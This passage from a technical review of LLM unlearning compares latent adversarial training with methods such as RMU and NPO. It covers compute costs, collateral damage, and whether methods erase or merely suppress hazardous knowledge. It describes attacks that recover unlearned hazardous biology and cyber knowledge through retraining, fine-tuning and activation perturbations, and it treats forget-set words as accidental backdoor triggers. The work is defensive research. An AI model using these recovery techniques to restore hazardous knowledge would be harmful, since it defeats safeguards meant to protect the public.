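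In the published settings for AGT-AO, Li, Zhang and colleagues train for five epochs, with no attacks in the first and up to four attack steps per update after that. TOFU's 10% forget set has 400 questions. If each one is paired with a retain-set question, training without attacks takes 4,000 passes. Running all four attack steps on every forget-set question in the last four epochs adds $4 \times 400 \times 4 = 6{,}400$ passes, which brings the total to 10,400, or 2.6 times as many as training without attacks. AGT-AO's gate skips some attacks, so the true number is lower. The count excludes the gradient-conflict penalty, whose exact derivative would require second derivatives.

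An attack step also takes less compute than a training pass. The attack starts at layer 10 of 32, so the earlier layers need to run only once, and it requires no weight gradients. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, and half of that is for weight gradients, each attack step takes about 46% as much compute as a training pass. The total is then about 1.7 times the compute of plain training.

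The attack adds relatively more compute to RMU. RMU's own loss requires a forward pass through only the first seven layers of Zephyr-7B and a backward pass through three. The LAT attack is optimized to make the hazardous text likely, so every attack step also has to run forward and backward through all the later layers.

### Measured costs

The clearest measurement of compute comes from jailbreak defense, not unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes used to train Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse harmful requests. Robust refusal dynamic defense (R2D2), which runs a GCG search for adversarial suffixes during training, needed 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training. The latent method, which attacks the input vectors and four hidden layers, needed 9 times as many. Attacking only the input vectors needed the same number, because one backward pass gives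 the gradients for every attacked layer. The latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of the team's measures.

R2D2 needed about 730 times as many passes as the latent method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. The pass count doesn't account for parallel processing, and GCG can test many candidate suffixes in one batch. R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and every training run took less than 12 hours, so the latent method must have used less than three GPU-hours.

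For unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues report that PARS added two hours to NPO training on both TOFU and the MUSE news articles. Training time rose from one hour to three on one benchmark and from two to four on the other, but their text and table are inconsistent about which benchmark had which times. They used two A100 GPUs for TOFU and eight for MUSE, so the added time was 4 GPU-hours for TOFU and 16 for MUSE.

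PARS also needed 50% more GPU memory on TOFU but only 15% more on MUSE, even though the TOFU model is much smaller. The size of the probes probably explains the difference. Each probe is a copy of the output layer, which is large in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model used for TOFU because the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. That model's four probes have about 1.05 billion weights in total, nearly as many as the model itself. The four probes for Llama-2-7B, the model used for MUSE, have about 0.5 billion, or 8% of the model's size.

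All of this takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. A developer with enough compute for unlearning can usually add a latent attacker as well.

### Why the damage spreads

An attacker can turn the hidden states of forbidden text into those of permitted text. Let $h_f$ be the hidden state for a passage from a hazardous virology paper, and $h_n$ the hidden state for a harmless textbook passage about the same virus. If the two are close enough that

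$$\|h_n-h_f\| \le \epsilon$$

then the attacker may choose $\delta = h_n-h_f$. The later layers now receive the same input as they would from the textbook. The trainer still lowers the probability of the hazardous paper's next word, and can do so only by also lowering it after the textbook passage. The attacker doesn't need to match the textbook exactly, because nearby hidden states usually lead to similar predictions.

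Such perturbations are likely to be effective attacks, because activations that represent the general subject of the hazardous text make its vocabulary more probable, which helps the attacker elicit the text. A retain set of unrelated Wikipedia articles does little to correct the damage, because few of those articles produce hidden states in this region. Adding harmless virology texts might help, but training on related texts can also reteach the model the hazardous material, as it did with RMU.

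The results for Latent Adversarial Unlearning fit this account. Adding the attacker to training lowered scores on neighboring facts in 11 of 12 comparisons. Stronger unlearning in general could also explain the drop, because the models trained with the attacker had forgotten more of the target knowledge.

### Harmless questions that contain forget-set words

Unlearned models can also fail on questions unrelated to the forbidden subject. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang Huu-Tien and colleagues replaced one wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in WMDP's forget set. This should make the questions easier, because "SARS-CoV-2" is an obviously absurd answer to, for example, a question about what happens when something compresses the facial nerve. The original Zephyr-7B did improve slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the unlearned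 models did much worse.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage. For unlearned models, each cell shows accuracy without the team's remedy, then with it. Adaptive RMU is a version of RMU that scales the random target to the length of the original activations.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget-set term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
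| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
| NPO, KL retain loss | 27.2 → 27.7 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 29.4 → 48.0 |
| NPO, squared-error retain loss | 26.2 → 28.8 | 56.2 → 56.7 | 43.2 → 46.3 |
| SimNPO, squared-error retain loss | 27.1 → 28.7 | 55.9 → 56.0 | 31.2 → 52.5 |

NPO with a KL retain loss lost only 2.6 points on ordinary MMLU questions, but a single irrelevant term brought it close to guessing.

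Huu-Tien and colleagues interpret this as an accidental backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by training a model on poisoned examples that link a trigger to a chosen behavior, along with clean examples that keep the model otherwise normal. In unlearning, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, and its characteristic words become triggers. With RMU, the chosen behavior is a hidden state near the random vector. Those words are rare in the retain set, so the model can easily lower the forget loss by reacting to them. If they are right, a longer target vector should cause more disruption, and accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as the team lengthened it.

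The proposed remedy, random noise augmentation, adds Gaussian noise to the frozen original model's hidden states at one layer when that model processes retain-set text. The retain loss then uses these noisy states, or the predictions computed from them, as its target. The method needs no attacker and no extra passes. It recovered 40% of the lost accuracy on the altered questions for RMU, 61% for NPO with a KL retain loss and 81% for adaptive RMU, but only 19% for NPO with a squared-error retain loss. Accuracy on WMDP rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points across the nine methods tested, so the noise slightly weakened forgetting.

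Standard ways of preventing overfitting were less reliable than noise. With parts of a layer randomly switched off during training, NPO with a squared-error retain loss scored 58.7% on the altered questions, but its WMDP accuracy was 51.9%, so it had barely unlearned anything. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, beat noise for SimNPO with a KL retain loss, by 45.4% to 41.9%.

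The theoretical support for adding noise is weak. Let $\eta$ be the variance of the disturbance that a forget-set term causes in the hidden state, $\nu$ the variance of the added noise, and $r$ how many times more sensitive the loss is when the term is present. The team estimates the probability that the noise-trained model resists the disturbance as

$$P \approx \frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+r}\right)$$

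With $\eta=\nu$ and $r=1$, this is about 35%, and it cannot exceed 50% however much noise the trainer adds. In practice, too much noise also lowered accuracy.

The derivation assumes that the finished model's hidden states contain the noise, but training adds it only to the target. RMU's retain loss is a squared error, so adding zero-mean noise to the target doesn't change the average gradient. For RMU, the benefit must therefore come from the randomness of individual updates, which the formula doesn't describe.

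Adding noise remedies this side effect with little compute, but it doesn't substitute for training against an attacker, since the noise-trained models relearned hazardous knowledge faster than the ordinary unlearned ones. The main experiments didn't include LAT or SAM, so they don't show whether adversarial training makes forget-set words more or less disruptive.

### What MMLU misses

MMLU averages 57 subjects, so a severe loss in one of them barely changes the average. In the AGT-AO experiments on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, gradient ascent with a KL retain loss lowered MMLU only from 58.1% to 57.6%, but accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65% to 32%. If every subject counted equally, this loss alone would lower the average by 0.6 points, which is more than the measured drop. The LAT baseline's large loss in computer security was similarly narrow, since its accuracy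 in college computer science didn't change.

Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of writing ability. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to give the right letter the highest probability at a single position, whereas a written answer can go wrong at any token. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 200-token answer has only a 13% chance of staying coherent. In Che and colleagues' benchmark, TAR preserved most of the model's MMLU accuracy but removed nearly all of its writing ability. TOFU's utility score can be similarly misleading. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with an ordinary retain loss lowered utility only from 0.59 to 0.53, but lowered fluency from 0.87 to 0.16.

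Writing tests and knowledge tests can each miss a loss of capability. In the jailbreak experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, training with latent attacks lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's score for written answers on MT-Bench from 0.633 to 0.586, while its MMLU score fell by less than two points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score hardly changed, from 0.839 to 0.829, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

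Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, recommend also testing models with questions they have to answer in their own words. They argue that MMLU cannot fully reveal excessive forgetting in methods such as NPO. In their survey of earlier evaluations, TAR had been tested on WMDP only with multiple-choice questions, which may be why its loss of fluency went unnoticed. They also found that fine-tuning on TOFU or MUSE texts before unlearning makes models noticeably worse at following instructions. Researchers who compare an unlearned model only with this fine-tuned one are therefore using a baseline that has already lost some ability.

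### The cost of tuning

A single training run takes little compute, but finding settings that work can take dozens of runs. For a latent attacker, the developer has to choose which layers to attack, the perturbation budget, the number and size of attack steps, and the weight of the retain loss. Trying every combination of four layers, four budgets and three step counts takes 48 runs. If each run uses twice as much compute as plain unlearning, the search uses as much as 96 plain runs.

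Combining LAT with RMU adds choices about which layers to train and where to measure the RMU loss. Sheshadri and colleagues kept both as they were in the original RMU method to limit the search. The best attack budget also depended on the layer attacked, with earlier layers needing a smaller budget. They also had to handle invalid numbers in the calculations to keep training stable. Adding latent attacks to R2D2 made training unstable, and they left that combination for later work.

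Settings don't transfer directly between models. AGT-AO attacks layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model and layer 4 of a 2-billion-parameter one. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that attacks in the first few layers and in the last third of the network worked less well. They also searched for the best gate threshold and tested different numbers of attack steps. Random noise also needs tuning. Huu-Tien and colleagues tried 10 noise levels for each RMU-type method and 14 for each preference-based one, then reported the best.

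Searching can also make a method look better than it is. If someone trains ten models that differ only by chance and reports the lowest score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Individual RMU runs on Zephyr-7B had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points in biology, so the best of ten would look about 7 points better than a typical run. That is as large as the improvement from adding LAT to RMU in the original experiment. Averaging three runs per setting reduces the expected advantage to about 4 points.

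### Conditions for a fair comparison

To find out whether an attacker is worth its cost, researchers should give the plain method the same resources and require it to preserve the same abilities. Let $s$ stand for a method's settings, $A_{\mathrm{attack}}$ for accuracy on the forgotten material after an attack, $U$ for general ability and $C$ for total compute. Each method should then solve

$$\min_s A_{\mathrm{attack}}(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U(s)\ge U_0,\quad C(s)\le C_0$$

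with the same limits $U_0$ and $C_0$.

Comparing the methods at equal compute means letting the plain method train longer. If AGT-AO runs its attack at every opportunity, its five epochs use as many passes as 13 epochs without an attacker. Researchers should be free to pick the baseline's best checkpoint from any of those 13 epochs. The compute limit should also cover the hyperparameter search. Reporting both passes and GPU-hours would help, since the two measures gave such different ratios for R2D2.

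Comparing methods at equal ability means comparing models that have lost about the same amount of it. In the AGT-AO paper, the LAT baseline had much lower utility on TOFU than AGT-AO. Retraining the baseline with several retain-loss weights would show how much it forgets when its utility matches AGT-AO's. The measure of ability should include related subjects, written answers and harmless questions that contain words from the forget set, because a method can do well on MMLU while failing at any of these.

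The baseline should also be tuned as carefully as the new method. Researchers should choose settings on one group of questions and attacks, test on another, and repeat the chosen setup with several random seeds. They should include a version that replaces the attacker's perturbation with random noise of the same size. Random perturbations gave part of the benefit in the experiments on Latent Adversarial Unlearning and SAM, so only the improvement beyond this version can be credited to the attacker's search.

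## Does hardening remove the knowledge or hide it better?

Training against an attacker is easier to justify if it removes knowledge than if it only hides it better. If a hardened model still fails WMDP's questions after an attack, the knowledge could be either gone or better hidden. To tell which, researchers need to test the model after retraining it.

### Removal, weakening and suppression

When an unlearned model fails to answer a question, the fact may be gone from its weights (removal), present in a degraded form (weakening), or fully present but blocked from the output (suppression). All three can produce the same wrong answers, but retraining should have different results in each case.

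| State of the fact | Retraining on other forgotten facts | Retraining on the fact itself |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Accuracy stays at guessing | The model learns it as slowly as a model that never had it |
| Weakened | Accuracy rises partway | The model learns it somewhat faster |
| Suppressed | Accuracy soon returns to about the original level | The answer returns almost at once |

The table describes a single fact, but facts in the same forget set can have different outcomes. If accuracy levels off halfway between guessing and the original score, training may have weakened every fact, or it may have removed half of them and suppressed the rest.

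Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, and the training data had reflected this, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning method and $Y$ the answer. The method removes the fact if and only if

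$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

Suppression leaves this mutual information roughly unchanged, while weakening reduces it. If the two years are equally likely at the outset, the original weights hold one bit about the answer. If the best possible reader of the weights could name the right year 75% of the time after unlearning, the weights would still hold about 0.19 bits. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a large model, because that would require training many models on different versions of history.

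Ordinary questions can't show whether hardening removed the knowledge or only hid it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that weight-editing methods rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger estimate how much information remains after unlearning with a test they call retraining on T (RTT). They split a set of facts into two groups, $T$ and $V$, and make the model unlearn both. They then retrain it on $T$ and measure its accuracy on $V$. Because the facts are independent, any improvement on $V$ must come from information that was still in the weights. The test works when one mechanism blocks both groups, because retraining on $T$ then also removes the block for $V$.

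Their main experiments used Llama-3-8B and five groups of 157 questions, with four groups as $T$ and one as $V$. The questions covered dates of 20th-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that share information. The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so that suppressing the facts in only one format would not be mistaken for forgetting them. They tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. Each was mild enough to reduce the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

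They summarize the results as

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate includes correct guesses, so if the original model scores 60%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. The methods may therefore have weakened some of the knowledge, but they did not remove most of the facts.

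Deeb and Roger did not test LAT, but they found that stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery of the knowledge. On the historical dates, they applied RMU so heavily that retain-set accuracy fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the forgotten material. In an appendix, they also tried many learning rates and recovered the knowledge from a model protected by representation noising, a method designed to resist fine-tuning.

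The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which the models had learned through fine-tuning just before unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU. A control model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easier to remove. TOFU's fictitious authors also enter the model through fine-tuning, so the TOFU results for AGT-AO and PARS may overstate how well those methods would remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

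RTT could miss knowledge that a model hides one fact at a time, because unblocking one fact would then do nothing for the others. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that was likely to hide facts selectively. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so blocking all birthdays would have failed. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and RTT brought it back to 83%. RTT could still fail if the model hid each fact in a different place, so a low score after RTT doesn't prove removal. RTT also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

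The long relearning attack by Xiao and colleagues uses the same design as RTT. NPO with SAM did not withstand it, so SAM seems to have mostly strengthened suppression in that case. No one seems to have published results from this test on a model unlearned with LAT.

At about the same time, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different approach in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They adapted known attacks on safety training to models unlearned with RMU and NPO, and concluded that both methods had largely hidden hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it. Some of these attacks had failed in earlier papers and worked only after being adapted to the defense, so a method that withstands standard attacks may still fail against adapted ones.

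### The case for removal

The argument for LAT is that an attacker can often bypass suppression by editing the network's activations. If training has to defend against every such edit, erasing the knowledge might be easier than continuing to reinforce the block. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that LAT does erase the responsible circuitry, though they don't claim to have confirmed it.

Their strongest evidence on unlearning is the two-example relearning test, in which models trained with LAT recovered less of their lost accuracy than models trained without it. LAT may have weakened the knowledge itself, or it may have only blocked access to it in a way that 20 small updates were too few to undo.

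The backdoor experiments are similarly ambiguous, because a broad block on harmful replies would defeat unknown secret phrases just as effectively as removal would. In the earlier toy example, too, erasing the fact did not lower the loss any more than hiding it did.

### Making suppression harder to undo

A method can also resist relearning by suppressing knowledge in several ways at once, as Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) designed theirs to do in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They suspected that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that blocks all the forgotten facts, so retraining on a few of them disables it for the rest.

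Layered Unlearning divides the forget set into parts, such as $A$, $B$ and $C$. It first unlearns $A$ while retaining $B$ and $C$, then unlearns $A$ and $B$ while retaining $C$, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage requires a block that applies only to $A$. If an attacker later retrains the model on $B$, the retraining should disable the blocks that cover $B$ but leave the one specific to $A$ in place.

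The first test of Layered Unlearning used a simple classifier that had to forget two groups of points, $A$ and $B$. Relearning $B$ restored accuracy on $A$ to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after Layered Unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, because relearning $A$ still restored accuracy on $B$ to 96%.

They then unlearned WMDP from Zephyr-7B in three parts, retrained each model on one part, and tested it on the other two. They retrained on either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text about the same material. The table averages their results over the six combinations of retrained and tested parts.

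| Method | Accuracy after retraining on questions | Accuracy after retraining on text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% |

With RMU, layering helped by 4 points against retraining on questions but by less than 1 point against retraining on text. An attacker who had only $C$ reached 26% accuracy on $A$ by retraining on questions, which is close to guessing, and 36% by retraining on text. Someone who tried only questions could have concluded that the model had lost $A$. With SimNPO, layering helped by about 9 points against both kinds of retraining.

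These experiments show that resistance to relearning doesn't require a method designed to erase anything. They don't prove that inhibitors explain the resistance in a large model, because Qian and colleagues did not locate any there. Layered Unlearning also trains against $A$ in all three stages, which might weaken the knowledge itself. But the researchers report that standard methods do not reach the same result however long they train. The inhibitor explanation extends fairly directly to LAT. An attacker who perturbs four layers can defeat a single inhibitor, so training may add inhibitors at several depths, which would also slow relearning.

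### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for signs of suppression inside unlearned models. For each neuron, they multiplied its activation $h_i$ by the effect of a small change in that activation on the probability of the correct answer:

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A positive value means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative value means it works against the answer. Erasure should reduce the positive values, while suppression should make the negative values more negative.

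Researchers made a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model unlearn facts about celebrities with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU and a preference-training method called DPO. The influence of neurons that suppress the facts generally grew by more than the influence of neurons that support them fell. The researchers call the suppressing neurons "spurious unlearning neurons" and conclude that these hide the knowledge, which is still in the model.

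The measurement has a weakness because it depends on the answer's probability as well as on what the neurons do. When two answers compete, the derivative contains a factor of $P(1-P)$, which is 0.09 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and 0.22 when it gives one third. Unlearning that lowers the probability from 90% to one third can therefore multiply all the influences, positive and negative, by about 2.5, even if no neuron changes its role. Negative influence would grow and positive influence would not fall, which is the pattern the paper interprets as suppression.

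A change to the training loss gives better evidence. The researchers added a penalty to gradient difference that discourages negative influence from growing, and called the result SSIUU. They then retrained the models on 10% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from zero to 48.1% with gradient difference, but only to 14.8% with SSIUU. After harmless training on 1,000 general instructions, the scores were 33.3% and 13.3%. Discouraging suppression made the forgetting last longer, as it should if suppression had been part of the problem. SSIUU did only slightly better than NPO on the same model, where NPO rose to 18.3% after retraining on 10% of the facts. Many of the scores match simple fractions such as 13/19 and 1/21, which suggests that the tests used few questions.

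Yang and colleagues did not include LAT or SAM in their experiments. Their penalty could be added to either method, and comparing each method with and without it would test whether adversarial training had been relying on suppressing the knowledge. LAT alone may miss neurons that suppress the knowledge if they act after the last layer it attacks.

### Networks whose weights people can read

In very small networks, researchers can inspect the knowledge directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained to recognize logical rules, such as four particular inputs all being true. The first layer's weights show which rule each neuron detects. The researchers made the networks forget one rule and measured how much its encoding changed, on a scale from 0 (no change in direction) to about 1 (an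 unrelated direction).

The researchers compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the rule and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the rule. The last two columns give the median number of retraining epochs before the network again detected the rule 80% of the time.

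| Method | Change in encoding | Retraining on the rule | Retraining on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 epochs | Never within 60 epochs |

Gradient ascent and the task vector stopped the network from detecting the rule but left its encoding of the rule almost unchanged. Retraining on other rules then often restored detection. Distillation produced a network that had never learned the rule, and this network detected it only after retraining on the rule alone.

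The team also found that retraining changed the weights almost entirely along the line of the original erasure. Usually more than 90% of the change's length lay along that line, compared with an average of about 42% for a random change to the four weights per rule. This measure ignores sign, so it can't distinguish undoing the erasure from continuing it, but the rule's recovery suggests that retraining undid it. Kodama and colleagues did not train their networks against an attacker. Adding an attacker to gradient ascent would show whether LAT changes the encoding or leaves it as intact as plain gradient ascent does.

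### Gradients that tell the attacker nothing

RMU can make knowledge hard to find by disrupting the search for it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why GCG does poorly against RMU. After successful RMU training, hidden states on hazardous text all lie close to the same vector $c\,u$, whatever the wording. Changing a token then barely changes the input to the later layers, so the gradient is close to zero and GCG has little basis for choosing replacement tokens.

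The explanation depends on the small differences between the hidden states and $c\,u$ also having small gradients. This isn't guaranteed, because a function can stay within a narrow range and still have steep slopes. The team did find that hidden states on forget-set text lined up more closely with $u$ as $c$ increased. But uninformative gradients show only that this search is difficult, not that the later layers, which RMU leaves unchanged, have lost anything.

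The same problem can weaken the attacker inside RMU with LAT. Let $M(\delta)$ be the hidden state after the RMU layer when the attacker adds $\delta$ just before it, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the attacker's loss. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}=\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_M \mathcal{L}$$

The trainer wants $M(\delta)$ to stay near $c\,u$ for every perturbation within the budget. As training approaches this goal, $\partial M/\partial\delta$ shrinks toward zero in most places. The attacker then loses the signal that would lead it to any remaining knowledge, so it fails whether or not the knowledge survives. Checking whether the knowledge remains requires attacks that do not depend on this gradient, such as retraining or perturbations added after the RMU layer.

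### Concentrated refusals

Abbas and colleagues examined how LAT changes the way a chat model represents refusal. They recorded the difference in activations between 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each main direction. The top two directions accounted for 54% and 20% of the variation in the model trained with LAT, 49% and 5% in the standard Llama-2-7B-chat, and 44% and 5% in a model trained against attacks on its input vectors.

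A refusal direction taken from the LAT model was the most effective at reducing refusals in all three models. LAT had apparently made refusal easier to isolate, and therefore easier to remove. The study examined refusal, which is suppression by design, rather than unlearning. Its LAT was also untargeted and perturbed only one layer.

If LAT had the same effect in unlearning, a hardened model's hidden states on forget-set text might differ from the original's along only a few directions. Undoing the change along those directions could then bring back many facts together. There is some reason to expect this, because Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly moves activations along dominant directions and that relearning quickly reverses the movement. Researchers could test it by applying the same analysis to unlearned models with and without LAT. But a model that had truly lost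 the facts might also differ from the original mainly along a few directions, so they would need a retraining test as well.

### Models that never learned the material

The results of all these tests are easier to interpret when compared with those of a model that never had the knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* trains two models with a billion parameters each, one with the Harry Potter books in its data and one without. The first has shared neurons, which are active on all text, and "sink" neurons. Each source of text activates its own subset of the sinks. Facts found in only one source tend to collect in that source's sinks, because fewer other texts interfere with learning there. Turning off the sinks for the Harry Potter books should remove what the model learned only from them.

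The researchers retrained each model on part of the books and measured its loss on other passages. With the sinks off, the first model learned at nearly the same rate as the one that had never seen the books. A standard model unlearned with NPO regained its familiarity with the books within 10 steps. On this test, turning off the sinks appears to remove the knowledge.

But the method doesn't remove knowledge in Deeb and Roger's sense while the sink neurons remain in the weights, because anyone with the model could turn them on again. To remove it, the developer would have to set the relevant parameters to zero, which the paper describes as an option. Retraining therefore shows how accessible knowledge is to the part of the network that is running, and can miss knowledge in a part that is switched off. The method also can't repair an existing model, because it has to be in place, with the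 sources defined, before pretraining.

In a similar comparison on Wikipedia, a model trained without a given article still preferred the correct answer for some facts found only in that article, presumably by inferring it from related material. Successful unlearning therefore doesn't always require the model to fail completely, and a method that prevents even these inferences does more than remove what the model learned from the article.

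In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared models that never learned hazardous biology with a model hardened by LAT. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology, then either removed them all or had a classifier check them again. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

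They also applied circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting, to the unfiltered model. One version added LAT, with attacks on six layers and four attack steps per update. Before any tampering, the versions with circuit breaking scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions than the filtered models did. By these scores alone, the hardened models would seem to have less knowledge of the material than models that were never trained on it.

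Fine-tuning reversed the order, with the filtered models now holding up better than the circuit-broken ones. When the team trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection from circuit breaking quickly failed, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' scores did not change. That text contained essentially no hazardous biology, so the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights. This is the most direct evidence that a model trained with LAT can suppress knowledge without losing it, but it covers only LAT combined with circuit breaking, and other combinations might do better. The filtered models also held up much better when the team fine-tuned on hazardous biology texts for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, although such texts can teach a model the answers anew.

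LAT did have an advantage under activation attacks, where the model with circuit breaking and LAT resisted better than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions. The filtered models resisted better when O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and scored the probability of each answer separately. They suspect that the attacks had taught the filtered models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a rise from 25% to the 40s under attack doesn't prove that a model had kept hazardous knowledge, especially if the attacker tuned the attack on similar questions. The layered models' scores after retraining on questions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

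### When suppression is enough

Suppression is enough against a user who can only send prompts, provided no prompt gets past it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal, but note that jailbreak resistance is hard to assess and that developers tend to overestimate it. If the knowledge is gone, no prompt can recover it, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every one.

Removal can also protect less than suppression when a user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages containing the answers, as a search tool might. Models that were only filtered answered well using the passages, while those that also had circuit breaking, with or without LAT, mostly still failed. The filtered models' behavior can be useful to a company that controls access, because the company could give trusted users a database of sensitive material and withhold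 it from everyone else. No combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

Customers of a fine-tuning service can undo suppression without meaning to. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training Llama 3.2 models on harmless instructions restored between 14% and 33% of the facts that existing unlearning methods had made them forget. Suppression may still be workable if the company repeats the unlearning after fine-tuning and tests each customer's model before serving it.

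Someone who has the weights can keep retraining until suppression fails, and a block that lasts for a few hundred steps adds little compute. If the knowledge has been removed, the attacker has to find suitable texts and teach the model the material again. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so compute is not much of an obstacle, but getting good data may be. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

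A person who asks a company to delete their data may care about what the weights contain, even if the model never outputs it. Suppression leaves the information in place for anyone who can read the hidden states. Before claiming to have removed it, the company would need to compare its model with one trained without that data.
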